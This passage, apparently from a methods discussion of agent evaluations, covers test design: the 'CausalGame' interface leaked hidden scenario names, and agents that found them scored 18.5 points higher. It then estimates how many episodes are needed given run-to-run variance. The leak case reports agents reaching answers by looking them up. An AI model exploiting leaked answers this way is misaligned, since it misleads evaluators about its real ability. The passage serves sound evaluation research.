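The test must also prevent the agent from looking up the answer. In CausalGame, the software interface accidentally exposed the names of the hidden scenarios. In trials where agents found the name, survival was 18.5 points higher on average than after Chen and colleagues removed the leak. A good outcome in such a trial is not evidence that the agent noticed or understood anything about the drones.

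Finally, the test needs many episodes, because results vary between runs. In three runs of ACED on the same 54 systems, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded fully on 43%, 22% and 31% of them. For a 10-point difference between accuracies near 50% to equal three standard errors, each version needs about 450 independent episodes, nine times as many as in each row of the CausaLab table. Running each system both with and without the disturbance would reduce that number, because some systems are harder than others whether or not anything is hidden.
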